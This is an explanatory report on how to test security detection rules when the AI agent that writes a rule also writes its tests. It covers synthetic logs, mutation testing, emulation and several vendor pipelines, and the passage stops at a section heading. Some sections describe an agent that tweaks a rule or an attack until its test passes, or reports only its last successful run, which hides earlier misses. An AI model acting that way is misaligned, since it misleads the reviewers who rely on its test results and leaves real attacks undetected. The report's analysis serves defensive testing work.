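# Testing AI-written detection rules when the same agent writes the tests

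## Detection rules, their tests and what independence means

Detection engineering is the branch of computer security that writes, tests and maintains detection rules. A detection rule is a query or pattern that raises an alert when log events match it. Language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and calls tools such as a query engine, now do part of this work. According to *AI Detection Engineering*, a guide from Panther, which sells a security-log platform, the company's customers already use AI in daily production to draft rules and generate tests for them. When one agent writes both a rule and its test, the same mistaken assumption about the attack can end up in both, and the rule then passes its test.

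### Telemetry and the rules that search it

Telemetry consists of the log events that computers, networks and cloud services record about what happens on them. Each event is a set of named fields with values. For example, Windows can record event 4688 whenever a new process (a running program) starts. The sample event in Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* has fields for the program's path (NewProcessName), the user account, the parent process and the command line, which is the text that started the program, including any options. The command line field is empty unless an administrator turns on a separate policy, which is off by default according to Microsoft's *Command line process auditing*.

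A second Microsoft tool, Sysmon, records the same occurrence differently. Its process-creation event includes the full command line (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024, *Sysmon v15.15*) and gives the program's path in a field named Image. Microsoft's *Sysmon Overview* describes a version that now comes with Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 as an optional feature. Sysmon does not analyse the events it records. A SIEM (security information and event management system) usually does this, collecting events from many machines and running detection rules over them. Two widely used SIEMs, Splunk and Microsoft Sentinel, each have their own query language.

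Sigma is a rule format that works across these products. An author writes a rule once, and a converter translates it into the query language of a particular SIEM. The SigmaHQ project maintains the main public collection, which has more than 3,000 rules.

### The example rule

Windows can run a program at a set time or at every start-up, through what it calls a scheduled task. Administrators use scheduled tasks constantly, and so do attackers, because a task can restart malicious code after a reboot. MITRE ATT&CK's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists well over a hundred groups and malicious programs that have used them. One entry gives the command that a downloader of the group APT3 ran:

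`schtasks /create /tn "mysc" /tr C:\Users\Public\test.exe /sc ONLOGON /ru "System"`

The Windows command-line tool schtasks.exe manages scheduled tasks. Here it creates a task named "mysc" that runs test.exe under the System account whenever somebody logs on. The following Sigma rule raises an alert on commands like this. It is a cut-down version of *Scheduled Task Creation Via Schtasks.EXE* (Roth, 2019) from the public collection.

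```
title: Scheduled task creation with schtasks.exe
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
detection:
    selection:
        Image|endswith: '\schtasks.exe'
        CommandLine|contains: ' /create '
    condition: selection
level: low
```

The title is a label for the analyst who receives the alert. The two lines under `logsource` restrict the rule to events about new processes on Windows. Under `detection`, `selection` names a group of conditions. The first requires the program's path to end in `\schtasks.exe`, whatever folder it is in. The second requires the command line to contain `/create` with a space on either side, regardless of case. Both conditions must hold for the same event because, as Wazuh's *Rules* explains, Sigma joins the fields within one selection with "and". With this `condition` line, the SIEM raises an alert when the selection matches. Longer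 rules use the line to combine several selections with "and", "or" and "not". The `level` is the severity of the alert.

Roth's full version excludes both events from built-in system accounts and a maintenance task that Microsoft Office creates. Such exclusions spare analysts a lot of pointless alerts, but an attacker who already controls a system account can create tasks without triggering the rule.

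The rule does not name event 4688 or Sysmon because Sigma leaves the choice of log and the translation of field names to the converter's configuration. *Detection Engineering* (2024), part of the documentation for Velociraptor, a forensic tool that runs Sigma rules, attributes inaccuracies and compatibility problems to this looseness. In this rule's case, 4688 events store the program's path in NewProcessName, so if the converter does not translate Image into that name, the rule can run without error and never match. Wazuh, an open-source security platform, guards against this by rejecting any rule whose field names are missing from its schema. This check does not catch a field that exists but is empty, such as the command line on a Windows machine with default settings.

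### True positives, false positives and missed attacks

An alert on a real attack is a true positive, and an alert on harmless activity is a false positive. Roth names administrative activity and software installation as the usual causes of false positives for this rule. An attack that raises no alert is a missed attack, or false negative. The example rule will miss any attacker who creates a scheduled task without schtasks.exe. MITRE ATT&CK describes several ways to do this, including PowerShell commands, the management interface WMI and direct calls to a Windows programming library. A rule could instead search for event 4698, which records the creation of the task itself. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025) lists this event among the log sources for the technique.

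As an invented example, suppose 1,000 scheduled tasks are created on a company's network in a month, ten of them by an attacker.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker created the task | 6 (true positives) | 4 (missed attacks) |
| Someone else created the task | 54 (false positives) | 936 (correctly no alert) |

Precision is the share of alerts that point to real attacks, here 6 / (6 + 54), or 10 percent. Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert, here 6 / (6 + 4), or 60 percent. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which ranges from 0 to 1 and is about 0.17 here.

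Analysts who investigate all 60 alerts can calculate the rule's precision but not its recall, because the four attacks it missed produced no alerts. Estimating recall requires a test in which somebody knows, independently of the rule, that an attack took place.

Precision also depends on how much benign data, meaning telemetry of ordinary activity, the test contains. With the same ten attacks but only 110 ordinary task creations, the same rate of false alarms produces six false positives instead of 54, and precision rises to 50 percent although the rule has not changed. A test with one malicious event and one harmless one gives no usable estimate of precision.

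### Four kinds of test material

Synthetic events are log events that somebody wrote or generated rather than recorded from real activity. A language model can produce them in seconds. Panther describes AI generating cases that should match and cases that should not, directly from the rule's logic.

Emulation means carrying out the attack technique in a controlled environment so that real logging records it. Many teams use Atomic Red Team, a public library of small scripted attacks, each mapped to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK.

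Recorded attacks are telemetry saved from an earlier emulation or a real intrusion so that others can replay it. For example, Splunk's *Schtasks* provides a Sysmon log from December 2020 and the command that loads it into Splunk. The log records a tester using schtasks to register a program in an unusual folder.

Historical logs are an organisation's own past telemetry. Almost all of this data is benign, so it is good for finding false positives caused by the scheduled jobs, automation accounts and patch cycles that Panther says synthetic data leaves out. It is of little use for finding missed attacks unless the organisation knows of an intrusion during the period the logs cover.

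### One agent, from threat report to finished rule

The author is the person or agent that writes the rule, and the tester is whoever produces the material for testing it. In the workflow this report examines, one agent is both. It reads a threat report, typically a blog post or advisory in which a security company describes an attack. It works out what the attacker did, chooses a log source and writes a rule. It then produces a test, by writing synthetic events or running an emulation, and states the expected result. It runs the rule, checks whether the alert came, and revises either the rule or the test until the test passes.

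A self-written test is one whose events, emulation or expected result come from the agent that wrote the rule. In Panther's account of current practice, AI writes, tests and submits the rule, and a human approves it before it goes live, so the reviewer sees a rule that has already passed its tests.

Published systems implement parts of this loop. *RulePilot* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that turns a plain-language description into a Splunk rule. The agent breaks the job into steps such as identifying data sources and setting filters, writes each step in a simplified intermediate form, and assembles the rule from the pieces. It then checks the draft for logical consistency, correct syntax and efficient execution, using feedback from a live Splunk system, and repeats the cycle while problems remain. The finished rules reached F1 scores of up to 1.00 in trials on Splunk.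 However, Wang and colleagues found that language models had trouble mapping fields and handling conditions, and they regard human verification as essential before deployment. Both weaknesses also matter for testing. An agent that uses the wrong field name in a rule, for example, may use it again in the test event.

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' detection rules without giving the agents control of the tests. A team at Microsoft attacked Linux machines, container clusters and Azure cloud services, and collected the telemetry. Agents then received threat reports, queried the telemetry and wrote rules in Sigma and Microsoft's query language, but could not alter the telemetry. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 65 percent of the weight on the quality of the final rule and the rest on intermediate steps such as finding the right report. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best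 of 16 model configurations across 50 tasks, scoring 0.637 overall and 0.372 of a possible 0.65 for the final rule.

### Test oracles and independence

Every test needs a way to determine the correct result, which software engineers call a test oracle. For a synthetic event, the oracle is usually the tester's label, which marks the event as an attack that the rule should match. For an emulation, it is the knowledge of when and on which machine the attack ran. In CTI-REALM, it is the researchers' annotation of each attack, against which they calculate an F1 score. A live SIEM is an oracle for syntax, because it rejects malformed queries, but it cannot show whether a valid query returns the right events.

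A test oracle can be weak even when the telemetry is real. Splunk's *Atomic Red Team* is a recording of four scripted ways to create a scheduled task, and its description lists all four return values as unclear. If a rule raises no alert on this recording, the rule may have missed the attack, or the attack may have failed and left nothing to detect.

A test is independent to the degree that it can fail when the author's assumptions are wrong. It cannot expose a shared assumption, which is a belief about the attack or the logs that both the rule and the test depend on. A test can be independent of one assumption but not of another. The example rule assumes that the log includes the command line. A synthetic event with the command line already filled in will pass whether or not that is true. An emulation on a Windows machine with default settings, read from event 4688, will fail. The same emulation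 on a machine with Sysmon would pass, but it would not show what the company's other computers record.

The value of a pass depends on what share of faulty rules the test catches. Suppose that 30 percent of an agent's draft rules are faulty and that sound rules always pass. If the faulty rules always pass too, 30 percent of the passing rules are faulty and the team learns nothing from the test. If the test catches four out of five faulty rules, the proportion drops to 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8 percent.

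### What author and tester may share

Assumptions reach both the rule and the test by four routes, which a team can close separately:

- Source text. Author and tester work from the same threat report. If the report mentions only schtasks.exe, the rule and the test will probably both leave out PowerShell, and this holds for human testers too.
- Conversation context. This is everything that the agent has read, written and received from its tools during the session. A tester that works in the author's context has the finished rule and the reasoning behind it in view while it writes the test.
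- Model. Two sessions of one language model have the same training behind them, and so may make the same mistake about a field name or an attacker's habits, even if neither session has access to the other.
- Test data. The author sees the events that will decide the result, or learns the result and revises accordingly. It can then fit the rule to those particular events. Withheld data, meaning attack recordings that the author has not seen and whose results do not guide its revisions, closes this route.

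When an agent writes and tests a rule in a single session, the rule and its tests share all four. If a fresh session of the same model writes the tests from the threat report alone, they no longer share the conversation context, but they still share the source text and the model. In CTI-REALM, the people who ran the attacks had no part in the agent's conversation, but they built the attacks from the same collection of reports that the agent reads, and the agent can query the resulting telemetry while it revises its rule. This sharing does no harm where the common material is correct and complete. However, Panther warns that AI-written rules can look valid while relying on wrong assumptions about attackers or log fields that come to light only in a real incident.

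## When the agent writes the log events that test its rule

Suppose an agent has written the example rule for scheduled tasks and now needs a test for it. The cheapest test is a single synthetic event with an expected result:

```
Image: C:\Windows\System32\schtasks.exe
CommandLine: schtasks /create /tn "updater" /tr C:\Users\Public\a.exe /sc ONLOGON
expected result: alert
```

Both of the rule's conditions hold, so the SIEM raises an alert and the test passes. The agent could write this event without knowing anything about attackers or Windows logs, because it could copy `\schtasks.exe` and `/create` from the rule. This is a restating test, meaning a self-written test whose event merely contains the values the rule looks for.

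### Four faults and one passing test

For each of four faults the rule might have, the table compares the result of this test with what would happen on a company's network.

| Fault in the rule | Result of the test | Result on the network | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error, such as a missing quotation mark | The converter or the SIEM rejects the rule | The rule never runs | Yes |
| A field name that the real logs do not use | Alert, because the synthetic event uses the same name | No event ever matches | No |
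| No coverage of tasks created without schtasks.exe | Alert, because the synthetic event names schtasks.exe | Attackers who use PowerShell or WMI raise no alert | No |
| Legitimate installers trigger the rule | Alert on the attack event, and no harmless event to test | False positives whenever such an installer runs | No |

The wrong field name is easy to overlook. Suppose the company collects event 4688 and its converter does not translate Image into NewProcessName. If the agent writes Image in both the rule and the test event, the test passes. The rule then matches nothing in the real logs, and the empty result looks the same as a month without attacks. Hanley (2026), in *KQL Detection of the Week*, looked at 22 rules from a single week and found that more than half depended on a column, event type, risk score or URL field that some organisations' logs may lack. Those rules fail silently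 where that data is missing. For example, a rule for Teams phishing fails if the logs leave the ExternalAccess field empty. Hanley counted rules that could fail in this way, so the share that fails in any one organisation may be lower.

Whether the missing PowerShell coverage is a fault depends on what the team expects of the rule. The rule detects tasks created with schtasks.exe, which is all its title describes. The gap becomes a problem when the agent or a dashboard records the whole technique as covered because the test passed.

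A test that consists of one attack event cannot measure false positives. A rule with no conditions would also pass, even though it raises an alert on every new process. The agent could add an event in which an installer creates a task and label it harmless, but it would have to know which installers do this and what their command lines look like.

### What a pass does establish

A passing test still shows that the rule is valid, that the converter can turn it into a working query, and that a single event can meet all its conditions. Checking that the conditions are compatible matters more in longer rules. For example, if an agent adds an exclusion for Microsoft Office's maintenance task that is so broad it also covers the attack event, the test fails and the agent finds the mistake within seconds.

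The team can later reuse the same event as a regression test, which is repeated to check that something that used to work still does. The rule may stop working after somebody edits it, updates the converter or renames a field in the SIEM. *Synthetics* (Hutelmyer, 2022), a post from the retailer Target, describes a system that sends a synthetic event to the log collector at fixed intervals. The event travels through the same systems as a real log, and the test passes if the alert arrives before a deadline. A tag on the event lets the alerting system keep the result away from analysts.

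Hutelmyer builds each synthetic event to match its rule's logic. This is the right design for checking the alerting system, because an event that should match but produces no alert suggests that part of the system has broken. He also expects these tests to reveal changes in a team's logs, but they can reveal only changes that also affect the synthetic event. If a Windows update renames a field in the real logs, the synthetic event keeps the old name and the test still passes.

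### Mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to check whether tests catch mistakes. A program makes small deliberate changes to the code, one at a time, and reruns the tests after each change. At least one test should fail each time, and if they all pass, the tests have a gap.

The example rule has two conditions, and a program can alter or delete each of them. The middle column shows the results with the agent's single attack event. The right-hand column shows the results after the agent adds two harmless events that the rule should not match. In one, an administrator runs `schtasks /query`, which lists existing tasks. In the other, a backup program runs with its own `/create` option.

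| Change to the rule | Attack event only | With two harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `/create` with `/delete` | Noticed | Noticed |
| Replace `\schtasks.exe` with `\backup.exe` | Noticed | Noticed |
| Delete the command-line condition | Not noticed | Noticed |
| Delete the program-path condition | Not noticed | Noticed |

Altering `/create` makes the test fail because the attack event no longer matches. Deleting the condition broadens the rule, so the attack event still matches and the test passes. Only a harmless event that the broader rule would wrongly match can expose the deletion. With the two additions, the tests detect 100 percent of the changes, up from 50 percent, and now protect both conditions against careless editing.

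The rule itself still misses tasks created with PowerShell, raises alerts on installers and uses a field name that the company's logs lack. Mutation testing can even count a correction as a mistake. If the program replaces Image with NewProcessName, it corrects the rule for this company. But the synthetic attack event has no field of that name, so its test fails, and mutation testing counts the failure as another change that the tests caught. Mutation testing treats the events and their expected results as correct and measures how well they detect changes to the rule, so it can't reveal a false assumption that the rule and the events share.

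In *Detection engineering in the AI era*, the security company Intezer recommends altering the attack, which it calls permutation testing. Intezer says a rule that catches one implementation of a technique will miss an attacker who uses slightly different tools or a different order of steps. Language models make it easy to generate many variants before the rule goes live. For the example rule, one variant might copy schtasks.exe to another name and run the copy, and another might create the task with PowerShell. The rule would miss both, and the agent would learn of a gap that mutating the rule could not reveal. Intezer gives no figures for how many faults this finds. When the agent that wrote the rule also writes the variants, they can include only the methods it knows about, and all of them will use the field names it believes are correct.

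### A maturity model's two statements about self-testing

Practitioners have noticed the problem. The *Detection Engineering AI Maturity Framework* rates how organisations use AI in ten areas of detection engineering. Its four levels range from no use to autonomous agents that propose, test and ship rules. The practitioner who wrote it calls it opinionated and invites corrections.

Its page on testing, *Detection Testing & Validation*, lists the restating test as an anti-pattern, a common practice to avoid. It describes an AI-generated test that repeats the rule's condition in a different form and so "tests itself, not the detection". It also warns against testing only on generated log lines and against checking that a rule fires on an attack without measuring how often it fires on benign data.

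Yet according to the same page, AI-written rules are safe to automate only if the AI programme that writes them can also generate and run tests that catch its own bad outputs.

The two statements are compatible if "programme" means an organisation's whole use of AI rather than one agent in one session. At the highest level of the framework, agents estimate false positives on the organisation's full historical telemetry and generate emulation scenarios. A rule that fails these checks cannot go live. The telemetry contains field names and installers that the agent did not invent. Such a programme could catch the wrong field name and the false positives in the table above, even though the same AI system starts every test.

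At the level below, though, AI generates tests "aligned to each new detection", and the team estimates false positives on a sample of past logs. A test aligned to the rule instead of the attack can easily be a restating test. The framework offers no procedure for telling the two apart and no measurement of how often AI programmes catch their own faulty rules. So the claim about autonomy sets a sensible requirement, but it is not evidence that any existing programme meets it. The framework's page *Maturity Levels* warns against autonomous pipelines without quality gates and calls weak evaluations at that level "an outage waiting to happen". A pipeline that accepts restating tests can still let a faulty rule through, even though it has a quality gate.

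### Google's Detection Engineering Agent

An agent can make the same mistake in its rule and its test even if it doesn't copy the rule into the test. Google's Detection Engineering Agent, which Google Cloud (2026) released as a public preview on 18 August 2026, creates its synthetic events before it drafts any rule. The agent is part of Google Security Operations, Google's SIEM. Users reach it through an AI client such as Claude Code, which calls the agent's tools over the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other systems. The agent drafts rules in YARA-L, Google's rule language, to search events in the Unified Data Model, a common format into which Google translates logs from different products.

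The work proceeds in five steps, according to Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent*:

1. The client passes the text of a threat report to a tool that returns one or more "threat detection opportunities". Each is a structured description of something the attacker did that a rule might detect.
2. A second tool generates synthetic events that simulate each opportunity.
3. A third tool checks whether any rule the customer already has matches those events. An empty result signals a gap in coverage.
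4. Once it has checked every opportunity, the agent drafts rules for those that no existing rule matched.
5. The client asks the user to approve or reject each draft and adds the approved ones to the SIEM.

Every step after the first depends on the structured description, and the drafting tool does not receive the report itself. According to the entry for the first tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the description contains a one-sentence summary, the ATT&CK technique, the attacker's procedure, the relevant log types, and lists of processes, parent processes, files, registry keys and user accounts. It can also include supporting evidence from the report. The same entry describes it as holding all the information the later tools need to generate logs, check coverage and write a rule.

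In a hypothetical case, a threat report describes malware that creates a scheduled task through PowerShell. The report also advises defenders to list suspicious tasks with schtasks.exe. The language model that fills in the description misreads this advice and enters schtasks.exe as the attacker's process. The description still looks plausible because the technique, Scheduled Task, is correct. The event generator then writes process-creation events in which schtasks.exe runs with `/create`.

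If one of the customer's existing rules resembles the example rule, it matches the synthetic events, so the coverage check lists it and the agent drafts nothing. The team then believes it can detect this malware. If no such rule exists, the agent drafts one from the same description. The draft searches for `schtasks.exe` and `/create`, so it would also match the synthetic events. In both cases the real malware runs PowerShell and raises no alert.

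The false report of coverage may be the worse outcome because it leaves the user no draft to review. When there is a draft, a reviewer can find the error by checking it against the original report, but not against the synthetic events. Google Cloud's reference warns users to treat the structured description as untrusted and calls for strict validation or human review before other tools use it to create rules. The warning concerns malicious input that could cause blind spots, but an accidental misreading can cause the same ones.

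Google's documentation does not settle whether the agent runs its drafts on the synthetic events at all:

- The drafting tool's entry in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* mentions that the resulting rules can be validated against synthetic events "if provided in the request". The request format below it has fields for the project, the customer, the region and the structured description, and none for events.
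- The coverage tool's entry in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* gives the validation of a new draft as one use. However, the tool accepts only events and runs them against the active rule set, and it has no field for a draft.
- Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* refers to "validated" drafts without naming the check that validates them.
- An earlier version of the instructions that guide the AI client, which Kortix's *detection engineering coverage evaluation* reproduces, ends with drafting and a summary. It contains no step that returns a new draft to the events.

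In an April 2026 interview with SecurityBrief US, the Google Cloud executive Jon Ramsey described another order, in which the agent adds new rules to the system and then runs synthetic logs through it to check that the rules "are active". A user could do the same by approving a draft, switching the rule on and repeating the coverage check. A match would show that the rule works in the live system and agrees with the structured description, but not that the description agrees with the report.

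Google's synthetic events test more than a rule's wording because they enter the customer's live system, which converts them to its standard fields, adds context about users and machines, and evaluates rules that combine several events. Google Cloud labels the events as simulated, hides them from ordinary searches and keeps the resulting alerts out of analysts' case queues. The generator fails if the customer has no parser, the component that translates raw logs into the common format, for any of the log types involved, so the test can catch a rule that depends on a kind of log the customer's system cannot read. However, it cannot catch a field that the parser supports but the customer's computers leave empty, as Windows does with the command line by default, because the generator can fill it in.

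If an event's timestamp falls outside the one-hour window that the coverage check covers, the event matches nothing, and the empty result looks like a gap in coverage. Google Cloud's troubleshooting guidance therefore recommends making sure that the events' timestamps fall within that window.

### How closely generated logs resemble real ones

The quality of synthetic events has so far depended on how well the agent knows logs. In May 2026, Microsoft published experiments that compared generated attack logs with recorded ones. Its researchers wanted an alternative to running attacks in a laboratory, which they describe as accurate but slow and hard to scale. They gave language models an ATT&CK technique and a description of the attacker's actions, and asked for log entries with realistic process names, parent processes and command lines. In one example, the attacker ran the Windows utility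 forfiles with an obfuscated command and passed the output to Python.

The researchers tried three methods. In the simplest, a series of expert-written prompts guided one model through the scenario over several turns. This struggled with complicated attacks, so they built a second system in which one agent generated the logs, another reviewed them, and a third suggested improvements, in a repeating loop. The third method was reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding better outputs. A separate language model compared each generated log with the real one and gave partial credit for equivalent meaning, with a penalty if the text was not identical. Real examples were scarce, so the researchers turned hundreds of training examples into thousands by rewording attack descriptions and swapping details such as program names.

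Microsoft evaluated the prompts and the three-agent system on three datasets. The first came from ten runs of attack simulations by Microsoft's threat researchers. The second was the Security Datasets Project, an open collection of malicious and benign recordings from several platforms. The third, ATLASv2, contains logs from two Windows machines on which researchers carried out ten multi-stage attacks. Microsoft used only the malicious activity from ATLASv2.

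The measure was recall, the share of expected log events for which the model produced a match. Prompting alone gave inconsistent results. The three-agent system raised recall on all three datasets, an improvement Microsoft calls dramatic. It did best with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and o3-mini. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Reinforcement learning looked promising but would need much more labelled data.

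Recall does not fall when the model produces events that should not be there. If a real attack left five events and the model produced those five along with twenty that could never occur, recall would still be 100 percent. A rule that matched only one of the twenty impossible events would pass its test.

Microsoft reports that logs from the three-agent system often had the right meaning and preserved the order of events and the links between parent and child processes. But they "still differ noticeably from real event logs", especially in process paths, command-line arguments and service names. The researchers accept that this limits the logs' use for testing how well rules detect attacks. They present generated logs as a complement to laboratory work, useful mainly in the early stages of writing a rule.

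### When the judge accepts a bare program name

Recall also depends on what counts as a match. Microsoft used a language model to judge this by comparing process names, parent process names and the meaning of command lines. The judge could accept `forfiles.exe` as a match for `D:\Windows\System32\forfiles.exe`. The two are equivalent for an analyst who wants to know which program ran, but a detection rule treats them as different strings.

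The example rule requires a path that ends in `\schtasks.exe`, including the backslash. It matches every real event in which Windows records the full path of schtasks.exe, but it does not match a synthetic event whose Image field contains only `schtasks.exe`. The judge would accept that event as realistic, so a correct rule would fail the test.

An agent that revises its work until the test passes can then make matters worse. It might replace the original condition with an exact match:

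```
Image: 'schtasks.exe'
```

The rule now matches the synthetic event but no longer matches any real event that contains a full path, so testing has made a correct rule useless. The agent could have corrected the event instead, but it cannot tell from the test result whether the rule or the event is wrong.

Other rules depend on the folder. A common sign of an attack is a program that has the name of a Windows component but runs from outside the Windows system folder, and an event that gives only the program's name omits that clue. The drive letter can matter too. The path in Microsoft's example is on drive D, so a rule that expects `C:\Windows\System32\` would miss the real event, and testing the rule on a synthetic event without a path could not reveal this.

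Command lines pose a similar problem. Two commands can have the same effect but differ in spacing, quotation marks or option order, and the example rule needs a space on both sides of `/create`. A more useful comparison for detection engineering would be to run a fixed set of existing rules over the real and the generated logs and count how often the results differ.

### Letting a script write the fields

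Keeping the language model from writing individual fields can also reduce such errors. *Introducing EvidenceForge* presents an open-source tool that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, built on this idea. A user and an AI model work out a scenario together, including the computers, the users and the attacker's steps. An ordinary Python script then turns the scenario into logs in more than 20 formats. Cisco Talos explains that invented field values and small inconsistencies would defeat the purpose of the data.

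The script creates one central record for each occurrence and generates the entries in every log format from it. A new process has the same process number and command line in the Windows security log and in Sysmon, but each log uses its own field names. If the script's templates are accurate, a rule that searches event 4688 for a field called Image will fail on these logs, although it passed on the event the agent wrote. The script also adds background activity, such as backups, web browsing and harmless events that look suspicious. If the scenario leaves part of the network unmonitored, the generated logs have the same gap.

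This makes a test somewhat independent of the author's assumptions about log fields, and slightly independent of its assumptions about ordinary activity. Cisco Talos does not offer the resulting logs as a substitute for production telemetry, and a company's own installers will appear in them only if somebody describes them. The attack still comes from the scenario, so if the AI model misreads the threat report and wrongly concludes that the malware used schtasks.exe, the script will produce consistent, correctly formatted logs that misrepresent the attack.

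## When the agent runs the attack that tests its rule

An agent can also test its rule by emulation. For the example rule, it starts a Windows machine on an isolated network, uses schtasks.exe to create a task that runs a harmless program, and waits for the log events to reach the SIEM. Then it checks for an alert. Windows and the sensor, the software that records activity on the machine, produce the event, so the agent no longer chooses which fields it has or what they contain.

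Researchers often evaluate AI-written rules without executing them. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026), a paper on generating rules for the network monitor Suricata, lists several earlier systems whose designers instead scored rules by text similarity or with a language model as judge.

### What real logging exposes

The rule with the untranslated field name Image passed when tested on the agent's synthetic event. It raises no alert on a real 4688 event, and the agent can open that event to find the correct name. The same run also reveals an empty command line if the test machine has the company's logging settings.

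Emulation can also correct a false belief about how the operating system behaves. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, describes a malicious document that causes Microsoft Office to launch mshta.exe, a Windows program that runs small web-style applications. Office passes the request to a Windows service, so the log shows that service as the parent process, where an author would expect Office. A rule that searches for mshta.exe with Office as its parent never fires on this document. An agent with the same false belief would put Office in the parent field of its synthetic event, and the rule would pass.

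Sometimes an attack leaves no event in the log that the rule searches. In October 2026, Hanley examined six rules that an automated pipeline had written about an attacker who destroyed resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Three of them could fire only if the attacker explored the account or read a stored secret, but they searched AzureActivity, a log that never records those actions. An agent could easily write a synthetic AzureActivity event in which somebody reads a secret, but if the agent actually reads a secret in a test account, no such event appears.

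### Which of the four faults remain

Emulation reliably catches the syntax error and usually catches the wrong field name, two of the four faults tested with a single synthetic event. It can miss the wrong field name because the test machine may log more than the company's own computers do. In *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity*, Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026) tested rules on a Windows machine with Sysmon and manually turned on a setting that saves the full text of PowerShell commands. A rule that searches this text can fire in their laboratory but match nothing at a company that leaves the setting off.

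Emulation catches missing coverage only if the agent runs an attack that the rule misses. An agent that associates creating scheduled tasks with schtasks.exe will run schtasks.exe to test its rule. The test produces real telemetry and triggers the alert, but the rule still misses attackers who create tasks with PowerShell.

The test can also miss false positives, because a newly installed test machine has no backup jobs, software updates or administrators at work. According to the *Limitations* page of one detection-engineering pipeline, a successful laboratory simulation does not prove that a rule will avoid false positives in a particular environment, or that the simulated behaviour matches what the attacker does in live operations.

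### What the author still controls

The rule's author chooses which form of the attack to run. Human analysts already get this wrong. According to Magonia's *A Five Year Retrospective on Detection as Code*, they sometimes build a test afterwards to match the rule or their own misreading of the threat report. Some guidance for agents encourages this. The *End-to-End Detection Testing Guide*, written for a pipeline of language-model agents, recommends generating telemetry "that matches your detection logic" and creating a custom attack where the standard ones do not cover the behaviour that the rule detects. This advice is reasonable for the guide's stated aim, which is to validate the rule's logic without replicating malware. But an attack built this way is still a restating test, even though it runs on a real machine.

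Software that chooses the attack based on the rule has the same problem. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a commercial product that matches rules to attack scenarios using details such as the rule's name, description and query. The example rule has schtasks.exe in both its title and its query, so the closest scenario would probably run schtasks.exe.

The agent also decides when to stop testing. Suppose a rule detects 30 percent of the ways to carry out a technique, and the agent tries ways at random until one raises an alert. The probability of an alert within three tries is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If the agent reports only its last run, the reviewer sees a detected attack but not any earlier misses.

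Finally, the author can alter the emulation after a failure. This is the right thing to do if the attack itself did not work. The agent has to find out which part failed before it changes anything:

| Did the attack work? | Did the log record it? | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | The emulation |
| Yes | No | The logging, or the choice of log |
| Yes | Yes | The rule, or the claim about what it covers |

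If the agent creates a scheduled task with PowerShell and gets no alert, the attack worked and the rule missed it. If the agent then changes the emulation to use schtasks.exe and the test passes, the passing result hides that miss.

### LimaCharlie's exercise with live malware

An agent has less control over the test when it runs malware that somebody else wrote. In *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, Botelho (August 2026) described such an exercise at LimaCharlie, a security company whose platform collects telemetry and runs detection rules. Botelho downloaded a sample from Malware Bazaar, a public malware collection, and gave it to Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude first examined the sample without running it, which is called static analysis, and found an archive that silently unpacks four files and launches three of them.

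Claude then wrote eight detection rules, set up a Windows machine in Azure, installed LimaCharlie's sensor and ran the malware. Four of the eight rules fired. Claude investigated and revised the rules, and all eight fired when the malware ran again. The Azure resources for the whole exercise cost about $0.36.

The first run was a real test because Claude had written the rules before it saw the malware run, and the criminals who wrote the malware knew nothing about the rules. It was still lenient in one respect, since Claude had already studied the file it ran. A rule that searches for the file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents, would fire on this file and no other. Botelho considers such rules fairly safe to trust without a run, and rules about behaviour harder to build and validate.

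The last run is much weaker evidence because Claude had already adjusted the rules to this malware. Eight alerts out of eight show only that the rules fit one sample on one machine. The same score could come from adjustments that would help detect other malware, such as correcting a field name, or from ones that would not, such as adding the name of a file that only this sample creates.

A fresh test would have needed a second sample that Claude had not analysed from the same malware family, ideally one Botelho had picked before the revision. Claude would have had to leave the rules unchanged, run the new sample and report the first result. To find false positives, Botelho would also have needed benign data from computers in ordinary use. The machine's $0.36 cost would not prevent such a test, but a suitable second sample may be hard to find.

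We also can't tell from the exercise how often Claude's first drafts fail. Botelho ran the same file with the same prompts several times and got different output each time, so another attempt might have produced two rules that didn't fire, or six.

### When the run that shaped the rule also tests it

Some workflows skip the informative first run. In the quick-start checklist of the *End-to-End Detection Testing Guide*, users run an attack, confirm that its events have arrived, write a rule that matches them, and check that the rule returns at least one event. If the check searches the same telemetry, it can catch little besides a mistake in the query, because the author copied the rule's conditions from those events.

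Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC* describes an agent that wrote rules from attack evidence already stored in Elastic's system. The agent immediately tested the rules on emulation data and got several hits. Elastic does not say whether the emulation data was separate from the evidence the agent had read, so it is unclear how strong a test this was.

*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) is a rare paper that reports both a score that prompted a revision and a score on other attacks. Its rules detect malicious prompts sent to AI applications and are generated by a fixed set of templates rather than by a language model. The first version searched for keywords and fired on none of 50 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection, so Maiorano rewrote the templates to use more flexible patterns. In a live SIEM, the new rules fired on 15 of the 50 AdvBench prompts but only 7 of 50 from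 another collection, HarmBench.

The two collections contain different prompts, so fitting to AdvBench may not explain the whole gap. Still, a team that tested only on AdvBench would have estimated recall at 30 percent, about twice the 14 percent measured on HarmBench.

### Who picks the attack in two other pipelines

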